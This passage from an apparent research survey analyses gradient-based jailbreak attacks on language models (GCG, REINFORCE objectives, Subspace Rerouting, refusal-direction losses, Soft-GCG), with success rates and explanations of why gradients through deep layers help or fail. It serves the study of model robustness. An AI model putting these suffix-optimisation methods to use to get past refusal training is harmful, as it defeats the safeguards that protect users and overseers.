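But this is a poor test of the goal alone, because the attack also lengthens the suffix when progress stalls, adds steps for difficult requests, and by default uses a different search method from GCG. The scorer that judges success assesses the same five qualities as the one that picks the targets, so some of the successes the search finds may be scoring errors. The comparison with other attacks used that scorer too.

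### Rewarding harm directly

Geisler and colleagues came closer to changing only the goal. They kept GCG's one-token swaps and its forward-pass scoring, and replaced the target string with the expected judgement of a classifier:

*J*(*s*) = Σ_y *p*(*y* | *x* + *s*) · *R*(*y*)

The sum runs over all possible replies *y*, and *R*(*y*) is the probability that a judge model assigns to the reply being harmful. If the judge is accurate, *J* is the probability that the attacked model gives a harmful reply, whatever the wording.

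Nobody can add up all possible replies, and sampling a reply is a discrete step with no derivative. REINFORCE, an old method from reinforcement learning, gets around both problems. Because the gradient of *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*,

∇*J* = Σ_y *p*(*y* | *x* + *s*) · *R*(*y*) · ∇log *p*(*y* | *x* + *s*)

This is an average over the model's own replies, so the attack can estimate it from a few samples. To reduce noise, the attack weights each reply by its reward minus the average reward of the others. If four replies have rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the harmful one gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and each of the others gets 0.1 − 0.37 = −0.27. The researchers also add a small constant for stability. The search then makes the harmful reply more likely and the others less likely.

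A refusal-trained model rarely gives a harmful reply at the start of an attack, so random samples alone would do little to guide the search. The attack therefore uses up to four replies: the usual target string with a continuation, a random sample, the model's most probable reply, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. Standard GCG is the special case where the only reply is the target string and its reward is always 1.

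On 200 HarmBench requests, the new goal raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. On Vicuna, an open chat model that is much easier to jailbreak, the rate rose from 86% to 95%. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal vectors when it processes harmful content. There the rate rose from 2% to 23%, and to 50% when the attack started from harmful replies by the undefended model, although the 50% covers only the requests for which such replies existed.

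These attacks used the HarmBench classifier both as the reward and as the final judge, which might inflate the gains. A second set of experiments suggests that this overlap is not the main explanation. The researchers applied the same goal to projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that moves a blend of tokens along the gradient and keeps pulling it back toward real ones, and used a different HarmBench judge for the rewards. Success still rose by 26 and 30 points on the two Gemma models and by 12 on Llama 3, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

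The new goal also makes each GCG step slower. In one comparison, steps took 9.4 times as long on average as with the target string, because the model has to generate whole replies and score longer texts. But the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers ran standard GCG for 5,000 steps on Llama 3, the new goal still did better at most time budgets.

Two further experiments on Llama 3 show that the benefit comes from using partial successes as new targets, much as in the method of Xiu and colleagues. Adding a random reply to the target string left the success rate at about 35%. Adding the most likely harmful reply found so far raised it to 56%, and adding the model's most probable reply brought it to 73%.

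GCG uses a goal twice, first in the gradient to propose swaps and then in the forward pass to choose among them. In their other experiment, Geisler and colleagues separated these two uses. When they proposed swaps with the target string's gradient and chose among them with the new goal, the attack still worked surprisingly well. Even when they proposed swaps at random, choosing with the new goal beat standard GCG by a large margin. A better goal can therefore improve an attack by keeping better candidates, without improving the gradient. The same could be true of the half-model attack, which changes every candidate's score as well as the gradient.

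### A verdict at full depth

The goal can't be the whole explanation, because a probe on top of all of Llama 2's layers gave GCG no clear advantage over a target string. Yet the REINFORCE goal, which also needs the full model, added 24 points on Llama 2. Both goals accept a wide range of replies, so breadth can't explain the difference in their results.

The two goals may also differ in how well they guide a search that starts far from success. The REINFORCE loss includes the target string from the beginning, so it can measure progress before the model has produced anything harmful. Later it adds harmful replies, and even the harmful beginnings of replies, as intermediate targets. A probe on the last layer supplies a single number. If that number barely changes from one swap to the next, it can't guide the search, even if many replies would count as success. This explanation is a guess, but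 a fairly small experiment could test it by running both goals on the full Llama 2 and recording how much the loss differs between the candidates in each batch.

Even the REINFORCE result is lower than the truncated attack's 70%, but the two rates aren't comparable because the REINFORCE experiments used different requests, twice as many steps and a judge that checked for harm instead of refusal. Their baseline was also higher, since the standard goal reached 32% on Llama 2, compared with 22% in the truncated attack's experiments.

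### Subspace Rerouting

Winninger and colleagues' Subspace Rerouting belongs to the same family as the half-model attack. It uses a modified GCG to adjust a few tokens until the model's internal vectors at several chosen layers fall in regions where the model normally accepts a request. Because the loss uses only those vectors, each forward pass stops at the deepest targeted layer, and the gradient computation starts there too.

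The attack has three variants. Probe rerouting places a linear probe at each chosen layer and adds up the verdict losses. Steering rerouting uses the refusal direction instead. It sets a target by multiplying the original vector's component along that direction by a chosen factor, then penalises the squared difference between the new component and the target. With a factor of −2, for instance, a component of 4 should become −8. A second term discourages other changes to the vector, but it made little difference.

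Attention rerouting targets attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that each draw information from selected earlier positions. In failed attacks, some heads drew mainly on the harmful words of the request, while in successful attacks they drew on the suffix. The researchers tried one loss that rewards this shift and another that shrinks the output of the heads most involved in refusal. The reported results use the second, which worked slightly better.

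They compared the variants with nanoGCG, an improved public version of GCG that uses the usual target string. They took the requests from a set of 60 they had selected from AdvBench to avoid near-duplicates. A language model judged whether the replies were harmful, and the researchers checked unclear cases by hand.

| Model | Probe rerouting | Steering rerouting | nanoGCG | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
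| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 53% | 0% |

The best variant succeeded 80–95% of the time on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Probe rerouting took a few seconds to four minutes per jailbreak, while a single nanoGCG attempt took 35 minutes to two hours.

An appendix reports that the baseline, nanoGCG, succeeds on Gemma 20% of the time with a single attempt and 53% with the best of ten, so the table seems to use the higher figure for that model. The 0% on Llama 3.2 3B comes from only 24 attempts. These details don't undermine the main result, because on the two Llama models, optimizing for the internal goal worked on most requests, while optimizing for the target string worked on almost none.

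Attention rerouting did much worse, with success rates of 14% to 34% on the Llama and Gemma models even with several attempts per request. Its 94% on Qwen is weak evidence for the method, because targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked about as well. Attention may be more useful as an addition to the usual goal. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) added an attention term to the target-string loss, which produced suffixes that worked on 1.1 to 5 times as many requests without extra computation.

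The gap between probe and steering rerouting is puzzling because the two should be nearly equivalent. Winninger and colleagues found that their trained probes pointed in almost the same direction as the refusal direction, and they suspect that they chose a poor steering loss. The problem may be the squared difference, which penalises a vector for going past the chosen value as well as for falling short of it, whereas a probe's loss keeps falling as the vector moves further to the compliant side. If this explains the gap, it supports the idea that a needlessly exact goal hampers a search, even when the goal is internal.

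### When the model recovers

Winninger and colleagues used Subspace Rerouting to attack Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with only three adversarial tokens, and varied the number of probes. When they targeted layer 5 alone, the search moved the vector across the boundary at that layer every time, but the vector moved back to the harmful side in the following layers and the model never complied. The attack worked in 54% of attempts when they targeted layers 5 and 14, and in all attempts when they also targeted layer 10.

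The researchers suggest that refusal has not settled into a stable form at layer 5. In the four models they studied, the refusal directions are nearly the same across layers from about two thirds of the way up, and a probe trained on one of these late layers also works on the others. Earlier layers lack this stability, so a suffix that changes the verdict at layer 5 may do so through features that later layers don't use. This fits the half-model study's finding that attacks on early probes transfer less well.

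The same paper reports that some successful attacks needed only a third of the model, which is hard to reconcile with the complete failure at layer 5. Longer suffixes might explain the difference, since the layer experiment allowed only three tokens.

The full success with three probes doesn't establish that a deep target is no obstacle. Layer 14 is close to the top, but the loss also gives the search nearer targets at layers 5 and 10. The gradient from the probe at layer 5 crosses only the first few layers, and the search can make progress there before it has any effect on layer 14. The researchers similarly say that early targets converge fastest and that reaching them makes the later ones easier. They don't report an attack on layer 14 alone, which would have been the most informative test of whether depth matters. If that attack failed, the early probes would be supplying guidance that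 a deep verdict lacks. If it succeeded, the attack's goal would look like a better explanation than the depth of its target.

### Off-topic successes

When an attack's goal contains nothing about the text of the reply, the model may answer an entirely different question. Winninger and colleagues report that this happened in a large proportion of Subspace Rerouting attacks, mainly when the adversarial tokens came before the request or were nearly as long as it. Llama answered almost all of their requests about bombs with recipes for cakes that had an "explosion" of flavour. In other cases, the model wrote a Python class named "Bomb".

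The researchers attribute the Python replies to their data. Almost half of AdvBench concerns computer security, so the probes learned more about hacking than about other kinds of harm, and a harmless programming task was an easy way to get an attack classified as successful. The probes also counted a cake recipe as a success, and in these cases the model had not refused.

The judge in this study counted such replies as failures, so they don't inflate the 80–95%. But they give more reason to suspect that the half-model attack's 70% includes harmless answers, since that attack uses the same kind of loss. The REINFORCE goal guards against such answers because its judge evaluates the reply together with the original request.

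The internal goal is also specific to the model under attack. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 3B never worked on the 1B version, while those made for the 1B version worked on the 3B version 16% of the time.

### One site or every layer

Cakar and colleagues tested internal goals on Llama 2 7B, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found at layer 14 of 32. Their five losses all measure the component of the model's vectors along this direction, but at different places. Four of them square the component, so minimising the loss pushes it toward zero. The "negative" loss leaves it unsquared, so minimising the loss pushes it past zero and as far negative as possible. For each loss, they optimised one suffix for 200 steps and tested it on new requests with three judges.

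| Loss | Where it applies | No refusal phrase | LlamaGuard: unsafe | HarmBench: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Layer 14, one position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Negative | Layer 14, one position | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Layer | Layer 14, all positions | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Token | All layers, one position | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| All | All layers, all positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Target string (GCG) | Output | 76% | 0% | 0% |
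| No suffix | – | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Direction removed from the model | All layers, all positions | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues report an advantage for the all-layer loss, which holds when success is measured by the absence of refusal phrases or by LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier. With the HarmBench classifier, the all-layer loss does worse, at 1% against 4%. The phrase list is a weak measure here, since it counts 39% of replies as jailbreaks even without a suffix, when neither classifier classifies any reply as harmful.

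The differences are also small, given that the test used only one suffix per loss. When Yang and colleagues repeated the standard attack on Llama 2 three times, with one adversarial string for many requests, its success rate had a standard deviation of 14.7 points. A gap of 7 points between two single suffixes could easily be chance. The test therefore gives little reason to think that attacking every layer is better or worse than attacking one.

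Even a clear win for the all-layer loss would be hard to interpret. The loss averages over layers from bottom to top, so the search gets gradients that pass back through only a few layers as well as through many, as it does in Subspace Rerouting with several probes. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage might come from a richer gradient rather than from the way the model stores refusal. The loss also applies the direction from layer 14 to every layer, including early ones where refusal may lie along a different direction. And some of its terms are constant, because the suffix comes after the request and can't change the vectors at the request's positions.

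In the last row of the table, the researchers removed the refusal direction from the model's vectors directly, and 62% of the replies were harmful. Suppressing that direction is therefore a good goal for an attacker who can fully achieve it. None of the suffixes came close to the same effect, which suggests that the attacks in these runs were limited more by the search, or by how much a suffix can influence the model, than by the choice of goal.

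### The same goal with a different search

Cakar and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the target string and changing the search. Their method, Soft-GCG, gives each suffix position a list of adjustable scores, one per vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the model receives a blend of token embeddings in those proportions instead of a real token. Every step from the scores to the loss has a derivative, so the attack can adjust all positions at once by gradient descent instead of testing hundreds of swaps.

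The method must end with a single token at each position, because a blend of tokens is not text. It adds random noise to the scores, to avoid getting stuck early, and divides them by a temperature that falls during the search. At a high temperature, the blend includes many tokens. As the temperature falls, one token makes up almost all of the blend at each position, and the attack finally keeps the highest-scoring one. This gradual change is meant to prevent the loss of quality that occurs when an attack optimises an unconstrained blend and converts it to tokens only at the end.

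On Llama 2, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes where GCG took 81, and it succeeded more often. These success rates come from phrase matching alone, so they warrant the same caution as the first column of the table. On Google's Gemma 3 models, the success rate fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. It was 100% on the smallest model, but that model had become incoherent. The researchers see the decline as a sign that larger models store refusal in a more distributed way. They also note that Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the method's search harder, so the zero may partly reflect too small a search budget.

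An attack with an even cruder goal got a much stronger result. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) combines a handwritten prompt template with random search. As Geisler and colleagues point out, it still tries to raise the probability of an opening such as the single word "Sure". On Llama 2 7B, the template alone never worked, and adding random search brought the success rate to 48%. Starting each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request brought it to 100%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The result was the same on the 13B and 70B versions.

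Like the instruction that Yang and colleagues add to the prompt, the template probably helps by making a compliant opening more likely before the search begins. The rise from 48% to 100% came from changing the search's starting point, not its goal. A target string can therefore be enough to jailbreak Llama 2 through all its layers if the search starts close enough to a solution.

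## Whether gradients fade or turn to noise on the way through the layers

The half-model attack on Llama 2 left half as many layers between the loss and the prompt, and its broader goal doesn't fully explain its success. The layers it left out may make the gradient flat or noisy. Software computes a gradient backwards, from the loss through the layers to the prompt, so the problem could also start at the loss itself.

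### The slope at the output

For a single target token *t*, the slopes of the standard GCG loss with respect to the model's scores *z* are

∂*L*/∂*zₜ* = *p*(*t*) − 1, and ∂*L*/∂*zⱼ* = *p*(*j*) for every other token *j*

Suppose the model gives the first word of the target string a probability of one in a million. The slope for that word's score is then −0.999999, where the steepest possible value is −1. The slopes for all other tokens add up to 0.999999, and most of that falls on the first word of the refusal. The standard attack therefore starts with nearly the largest possible gradient at the output. This gradient fades only when the target becomes likely, and by then the attack has nearly succeeded.

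The size of a probe's gradient can depend heavily on how the attacker writes the loss. Let *s* be the probe's score, positive for refusal, and σ the sigmoid. The attacker can minimise −log(1 − σ(*s*)), the loss for the verdict "comply", or maximise −log σ(*s*), the loss for the current verdict "refuse". Both push the score down and rank suffixes in the same order. But at a score of 20, the slope's magnitude is almost exactly 1 for the "comply" loss and about 0.000000002 for the "refuse" loss. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' formula for their attack maximises the loss for the model's current verdict.

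The rounding that can cause errors in a probe in half precision also occurs in 32-bit arithmetic. Just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, and software that computes the slope as σ(*s*) − 1 gets zero. A careful 32-bit calculation can still distinguish the candidates' losses, so GCG could use its forward passes to choose among them, but in half precision even the loss rounds to zero.

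A score of 20 is plausible. The probe adds up 4,096 weighted numbers, and its training procedure could move each weight by about 0.001 per step. If the numbers in the vector have a typical size of 1, five steps in a consistent direction would move the score by about 20.

This derivation might explain why the probe on top of the full Llama 2 was such a poor target, but nobody has shown that it does. For the explanation to hold, scores would have to be much higher at the top of the model than in the middle, because the half-depth probe had the same kind of loss and worked well. Saturation can't explain why the attack with a target string reached only 22%, because that loss starts out steep.

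### Classifiers that are too confident

Gradients can be exactly zero in ordinary classifiers. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained image models, with no defences against attacks, to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that the models became extremely confident. For one of them, a small residual network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of every attack, on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles.

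In their worked example, the network's two scores for one image were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the less likely class was then about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the software rounded to zero, so the gradient disappeared. For a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient stayed nonzero. A probe with a single output loses its gradient more easily than this two-output network, because its sigmoid rounds to 1 at a score of about 17, and subtracting 1 then gives zero.

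The zeros made the residual network look perfectly robust. Attacks using the usual loss never succeeded, even when they could change every pixel to any value. When Mahmood and colleagues replaced that loss with the plain difference between the two scores, the same attack succeeded every time when given the same freedom to change pixels. An attack on a probe can do the equivalent by pushing down the raw score *s*, whose slope doesn't shrink as confidence grows.

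Rescaling the scores can also fix the problem. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that it worked for an image classifier whose gradient had vanished at almost every pixel. Vanishing gradients also made defensive distillation, an early image defence, look stronger than it was.

Severe cases seem to be rare, though. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, designed a loss that keeps rounding errors small and tested it on 15 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Switching from the usual loss to theirs lowered measured robustness by at most 3.2 percentage points for 14 of the classifiers, and from 79% to 40% for the other. Rounding can therefore badly weaken an attack, but experimenters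 should check that it has before blaming it.

The analysis by Yu and colleagues also supports the contrast between a target string and a probe's current verdict. If an attack pushes a model away from its current answer, then until it succeeds its gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of that answer, which is tiny when the model is confident. If the attack instead pulls the model toward a chosen answer, the gradient depends on the gap between the probabilities of the current and chosen answers, which is close to its maximum when the model is confident.

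### The route back through the layers

Below the output, each layer can change the gradient's size and direction. Llama 2 adds something to the residual stream 64 times, once for attention and once for the MLP in each of its 32 layers. If *Jₖ* is the matrix that describes how the *k*-th addition responds to a small change in the stream, the gradient at the input is

*g*(input) = (*I* + *J₁*)ᵀ (*I* + *J₂*)ᵀ … (*I* + *J₆₄*)ᵀ *g*(top)

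The identity matrix *I* is there because each step keeps the old stream and adds to it. Without it, a modest loss at every step would be serious. If each step multiplied the gradient by 0.9, only 0.1% of it would remain after 64 steps. With only two additions, the product expands to

*I* + *J₁*ᵀ + *J₂*ᵀ + *J₁*ᵀ*J₂*ᵀ

so part of the gradient skips both additions and arrives unchanged.

That untouched part of the gradient is of limited help to a jailbreak search because it stays at the position where the loss is computed from the stream, which comes after the suffix. Only attention moves information between positions, so the gradient has to pass through at least one attention step to reach a suffix token. It can do so at any layer and skip the rest, so it has short routes even in a deep model.

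With residual connections, the bigger danger is that the gradient grows. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated that in networks with random weights, the gradient's variance doubles at every step without normalisation, but grows only in proportion to the number of steps with it. Normalisation slows the growth because each addition makes the stream longer, and later steps divide the stream by its length before using it, so a fixed small change has less and less effect. If each addition contributes the same variance, step *k* multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + 1/*k*. After 64 steps, the variance has grown about 64-fold, and the gradient's size, which is the square root of the variance, has grown about eightfold.

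Normalisation matters even more for attention. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) derives that the gradients for attention's query weights grow with the cube of the input's variance. Doubling the variance would make them eight times as large, but normalisation holds it at 1. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) gives similar formulas for the other components of a transformer, the type of network used in Llama 2.

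These theories assume random weights or make other simplifications, so they may not describe a trained model accurately. But every update to Llama 2's first layers relied on a gradient that had passed back through all the later layers, so the model could hardly have learned if that gradient had regularly vanished.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient can keep its size and still be useless. Balduzzi and colleagues call gradients shattered when knowing the gradient at one input tells you almost nothing about the gradient at another. They built networks that take one number and output another, and plotted the slope at 256 inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers and no residual connections, it looked like white noise.

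The networks consist of rectifiers, units that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Gradients flow only through active units. The researchers assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the layer's units are active for both of two inputs. Half of the units active for one input are then also active for the other, so each further layer halves the overlap between the paths the two gradients take. After *L* layers, the correlation between the gradients is 1/2ᴸ.

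A residual connection always passes the gradient for both inputs. If the connection and the layer contribute equally, the shared part is (1 + ½)/2 = ¾ at each step. With normalisation, later layers contribute less relative to the connection, so the correlation between the two inputs' gradients falls much more slowly.

| Network | Correlation after *L* layers | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
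| No residual connections | 1/2*ᴸ* | 0.00002 | 0.0000000002 |
| Residual connections | (3/4)*ᴸ* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Residual connections and normalisation | about 1/√*L* | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Scaling down each layer's contribution can improve the last row further. With a factor of 0.1, the predicted correlation is still 0.7 after 100 layers.

This bears directly on GCG because a token swap is a large step. The exact change in the loss from replacing token *a* with token *b* depends on every gradient along the line between their embeddings:

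*L*(*b*) − *L*(*a*) = (*e_b* − *e_a*) · ∫₀¹ ∇*L*(*e_a* + *u*(*e_b* − *e_a*)) d*u*

GCG uses only the gradient at *u* = 0. If the gradients further along the line are unrelated to it, the estimate predicts the swap's effect poorly, however large the gradient is.

Llama 2 has both residual connections and normalisation, so the table's last row matches it most closely. By that rule, doubling the depth reduces the correlation by about 30%. Counting attention and MLP steps separately lowers both values but leaves their ratio the same. A 30% reduction is mild, and the theory can't convert it into an attack success rate.

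Much of the theory may also not apply to Llama 2. The model's units are smooth, so their gradients don't jump as a rectifier's do. The theory leaves out attention and compares typical pairs of inputs, whereas two prompts that differ in one token have much more in common. It also describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. Their work explains how depth could turn a gradient to noise and why residual connections limit this, but not how noisy the gradients of a trained Llama 2 are.

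### Why GCG barely notices size

GCG is unusually tolerant of small gradients because it uses them only to rank candidates. As *TAO-Attack* (2026) writes the calculation, the score of a candidate token *v* is the product of its embedding and the gradient at the current token:

*g_v* = *e_v* · ∇*L*

If the layers shrink the gradient to a millionth of its size, scores of −3, −2 and 1 become −0.000003, −0.000002 and 0.000001. Their order stays the same, so the shortlist does too. Each position in the suffix has its own shortlist, so the shortlists also stay the same if the gradient shrinks more at some positions than at others.

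This tolerance ends when the scores are small enough for rounding to affect their order. The smallest positive number in half precision is about 0.00000006. Scores near that size are rounded to a few values, and smaller ones become zero, so GCG's shortlist of tokens becomes arbitrary. Enlarging the gradient afterwards can't restore the lost order. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes the same point about image attacks that use only the sign of each gradient entry, since zero has no sign. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass can help, but only if the slope at the output hasn't already become zero.

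Noise has no such threshold, because its effect depends on its size relative to the scores. Errors of 2 can change the order of the scores −3, −2 and 1, and they still can if the scores and errors are all a million times smaller. Noise is therefore more likely than a flat gradient to be the problem, except when a probe is saturated.

One measurement on Llama 2 is also weak evidence against flatness. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) estimated the gradient of the probability that a model does not refuse a prompt. It did this by adding random vectors to the prompt's embeddings, sampling replies and measuring how much the share of refusals changed. The estimated gradient tended to be larger for malicious prompts than for harmless ones, both on the 7B chat version of Llama 2 and on Vicuna.

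Most of those malicious prompts were existing jailbreaks, which a model may refuse on some attempts and answer on others. The share of refusals for such prompts varies between samples by chance, which alone makes the estimated gradient larger. If the model refuses a request every time, even after the random changes, the method estimates a gradient of zero. The result therefore applies better to prompts close to success than to the usual starting point of a GCG search.

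### How well gradients predict real changes

The most direct evidence about noise comes from research on how models work. In activation patching, researchers replace an internal vector with one from a different run and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the same change from the gradient, without running the model again for each replacement. GCG makes the same kind of first-order estimate for a token swap, so the errors in attribution patching show how far such estimates can be trusted.

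The accuracy of the estimates varies widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the estimates with the measured effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, the latter indistinguishable from no relationship.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces the errors to curvature. If *δ* is the change to the vector, *g* the gradient and *H* the matrix of second derivatives, the change in the output is approximately

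*g* · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so it fails when the second is large. On the same language task, the paper treats the second term as dominant in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, but treats attribution patching as accurate for GPT-2. Depth alone evidently doesn't determine how noisy a gradient is.

The accuracy of the estimates also depends on where the change is made. *RelP* (2025) cites earlier findings that they are especially poor in the residual stream, because the vectors there are large and normalisation responds to them nonlinearly. They are also poor at the first MLP of the smallest version of GPT-2, which works almost like an extension of the embedding table. If Llama 2 has a similar weakness near the bottom, it affects attacks on half the model and on the whole model alike, since both gradients cross those layers. It could then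 make GCG less efficient, but it would not explain the gap between 70% and 22%.

In the robot-control models, some results conflict with the idea that gradients get noisier as they pass back through more layers. For several kinds of perturbation, the estimates were reasonably good in early layers but increasingly understated the effect in later ones. Late-layer gradients should have been more accurate under this idea, because they pass through fewer layers on the way back from the output. Perhaps the replaced vectors differed more in later layers, which would make the step larger and the curvature more important.

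### One target string at several depths

Keeping the target string and shortening the model would be a cleaner test of depth, but a shortened model needs an added output stage. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, used Balcony, a method meant to save computation by letting a model answer before it has run all its layers. Balcony keeps the original model frozen and adds one transformer block at each exit, trained to reproduce the full model's predictions.

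The researchers placed exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of two 32-layer models. They ran GCG for 150 steps against each exit and against the full model, using 50 requests from each of two collections, and judged the results with the HarmBench classifier.

| Model and requests | Exit after layer 15 | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 36% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 46% | 54% |
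| Llama 3 8B, HarmBench | 4% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B, AdvBench | 2% | 28% |

The full model was the easiest to attack, but it should have been the hardest if extra layers ruined the gradient. The loss on the target string also fell lowest on the full model and stayed highest at layer 15, for both models and both collections. On Llama 3, the final loss at layer 15 was about three times that of the full model.

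The success rates for Llama 2 are weak evidence on their own, because the full model yielded only four more successes out of 50 in each collection, which could easily be chance. The gap for Llama 3 is too large to explain so easily by chance, and the losses follow the same order throughout. So with a target string, GCG made more progress on the full model even though the gradient had a longer path.

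But the exits are also less capable than the full model. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, Llama 3's accuracy was 52% at layer 15 and 79% at full depth. A weaker exit may fail to give a harmful answer even after a good attack, or may assign the target string a lower probability regardless of the suffix. The researchers trained the added blocks on general text rather than on refusals, and they describe their findings as associative.

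It is also unclear how much refusal the attacks had to overcome. Najmuldeen and Mousavi call the frozen model safety-aligned, but also describe it as pretrained Llama 2 7B and don't say that they used the chat version. If they attacked the base models, the experiment shows how depth affects GCG's ability to force a particular sentence, which is evidence about gradients but not about refusal training.

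Even if the models were refusal-trained, the results wouldn't contradict the half-model attack. The exit study tested each suffix on the exit it was optimised against, while Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested theirs on the full model. Their attack also targeted a probe, and a probe's score near the top of the model could saturate or respond erratically to prompt changes even when the gradient for a target string is still useful.

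### The missing measurements

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report no gradient measurements that could test their explanation for the decline beyond 60% depth. The exit study reports losses and success rates but no gradients. Work on surrogate gradients has compared gradients with the loss layer by layer in Llama 2, but not for probes at different depths. Nobody has published the size of the gradient that reaches the suffix from each probe, how often it is exactly zero, or how well it predicts the effect of real token swaps.

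Measuring all three would take fairly little compute. An experimenter could take a few hundred suffixes from the middle of a search and compute the gradient from probes at layers 16 and 32. For a random sample of swaps, they could then compare the ranking each gradient predicts with the real changes in that probe's raw score. If the gradients at layer 32 are mostly zeros, saturation is the cause, and attacking the raw score should fix it. If they are nonzero but rank the swaps much less accurately than those at layer 16, the extra layers add noise. If both rank the swaps equally well, the gradient's path through the layers doesn't explain why attacking half of Llama 2 works better.

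Another test, which needs no probe, would be to take the suffixes that the exit study optimised at layer 15 and run them on the full model. If they worked better than suffixes optimised on the full model, the shorter path would have an advantage even with an ordinary target string.

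## From a gradient to a changed word: errors caused by discrete text

GCG may pick the wrong token even if the gradient reaches the prompt intact through all 32 layers of Llama 2, because swapping a token is a large step and the gradient is reliable only for small ones. On this view, the error comes from the size of the step rather than the number of layers, although the two could be related.

Researchers learned early not to rely too heavily on the gradient estimate. According to *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), HotFlip (2018) made the replacement with the lowest gradient value. AutoPrompt (2020) and then GCG instead sampled from a list of leading candidates. Li, Guo and colleagues point out in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) that an accurate gradient would make the list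 unnecessary, because the top candidate would always be the best one.

### How a good gradient picks a bad swap

Let *δ* = *e_b* − *e_a* be the jump from the current token's embedding to the candidate's, and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the embedding moves a fraction *t* of the way, the loss changes by approximately

*t* (∇*L* · *δ*) + ½ *t*² (*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*)

GCG, like attribution patching, keeps only the first term. At *t* = 0.01 the missing curvature hardly matters, because *t*² is only 0.0001, but a real swap always has *t* = 1. Suppose GCG is comparing two swaps:

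| Swap | Predicted change in loss | Added by curvature | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

GCG ranks token A above token B, but only switching to B lowers the loss. The gradient is right about A's direction, since moving a third of the way toward A would lower the loss by 0.1, but GCG can't make that move because no token exists at that point.

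The forward passes correct this mistake if B is in the batch. In its original setting, GCG shortlists 256 tokens at each of 20 positions, which makes 5,120 swaps, and tests 512 of them per step. Any given swap on the shortlist is so tested in about one step out of ten. If 256 other tokens at B's position look better than B, B isn't shortlisted and GCG can't test it in that step.

Long jumps make the problem worse. As *TAO-Attack* explains, GCG scores a jump by its length times its cosine with the downhill direction. A jump of length 3 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.9, while a jump of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.8. GCG therefore ranks the long, badly aligned jump higher, even though the long jump's curvature term would be nine times as large if the loss curved equally in both directions. TAO-Attack shortlists jumps by cosine alone and considers length afterwards.

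### How poor the ranking is

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, measured the error. They optimised a one-token suffix for 100 steps and, at every tenth step, compared the gradient's ranking of its top 64 tokens with the ranking of those tokens by actual loss. The agreement was 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Adding a penalty for distance from the current token raised it to 0.285.

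This is a small test, with 640 comparisons and an unusually short suffix. It also covers only tokens that the gradient had already placed near the top, so it doesn't measure how well the gradient draws up the shortlist. A benchmark in *Claudini* (2026) suggests that full-depth gradients are very useful for choosing which swaps to try, even if they can't put the best candidates in order. The task was to force a model to produce ten random tokens by choosing a 15-token input, with no harmful request and so no refusal to overcome. With equal computation, GCG reached an average loss of 4.43 across five models, while a random search that used no gradients reached 12.33. On Llama 2 alone, the figures were 4.15 and 9.82.

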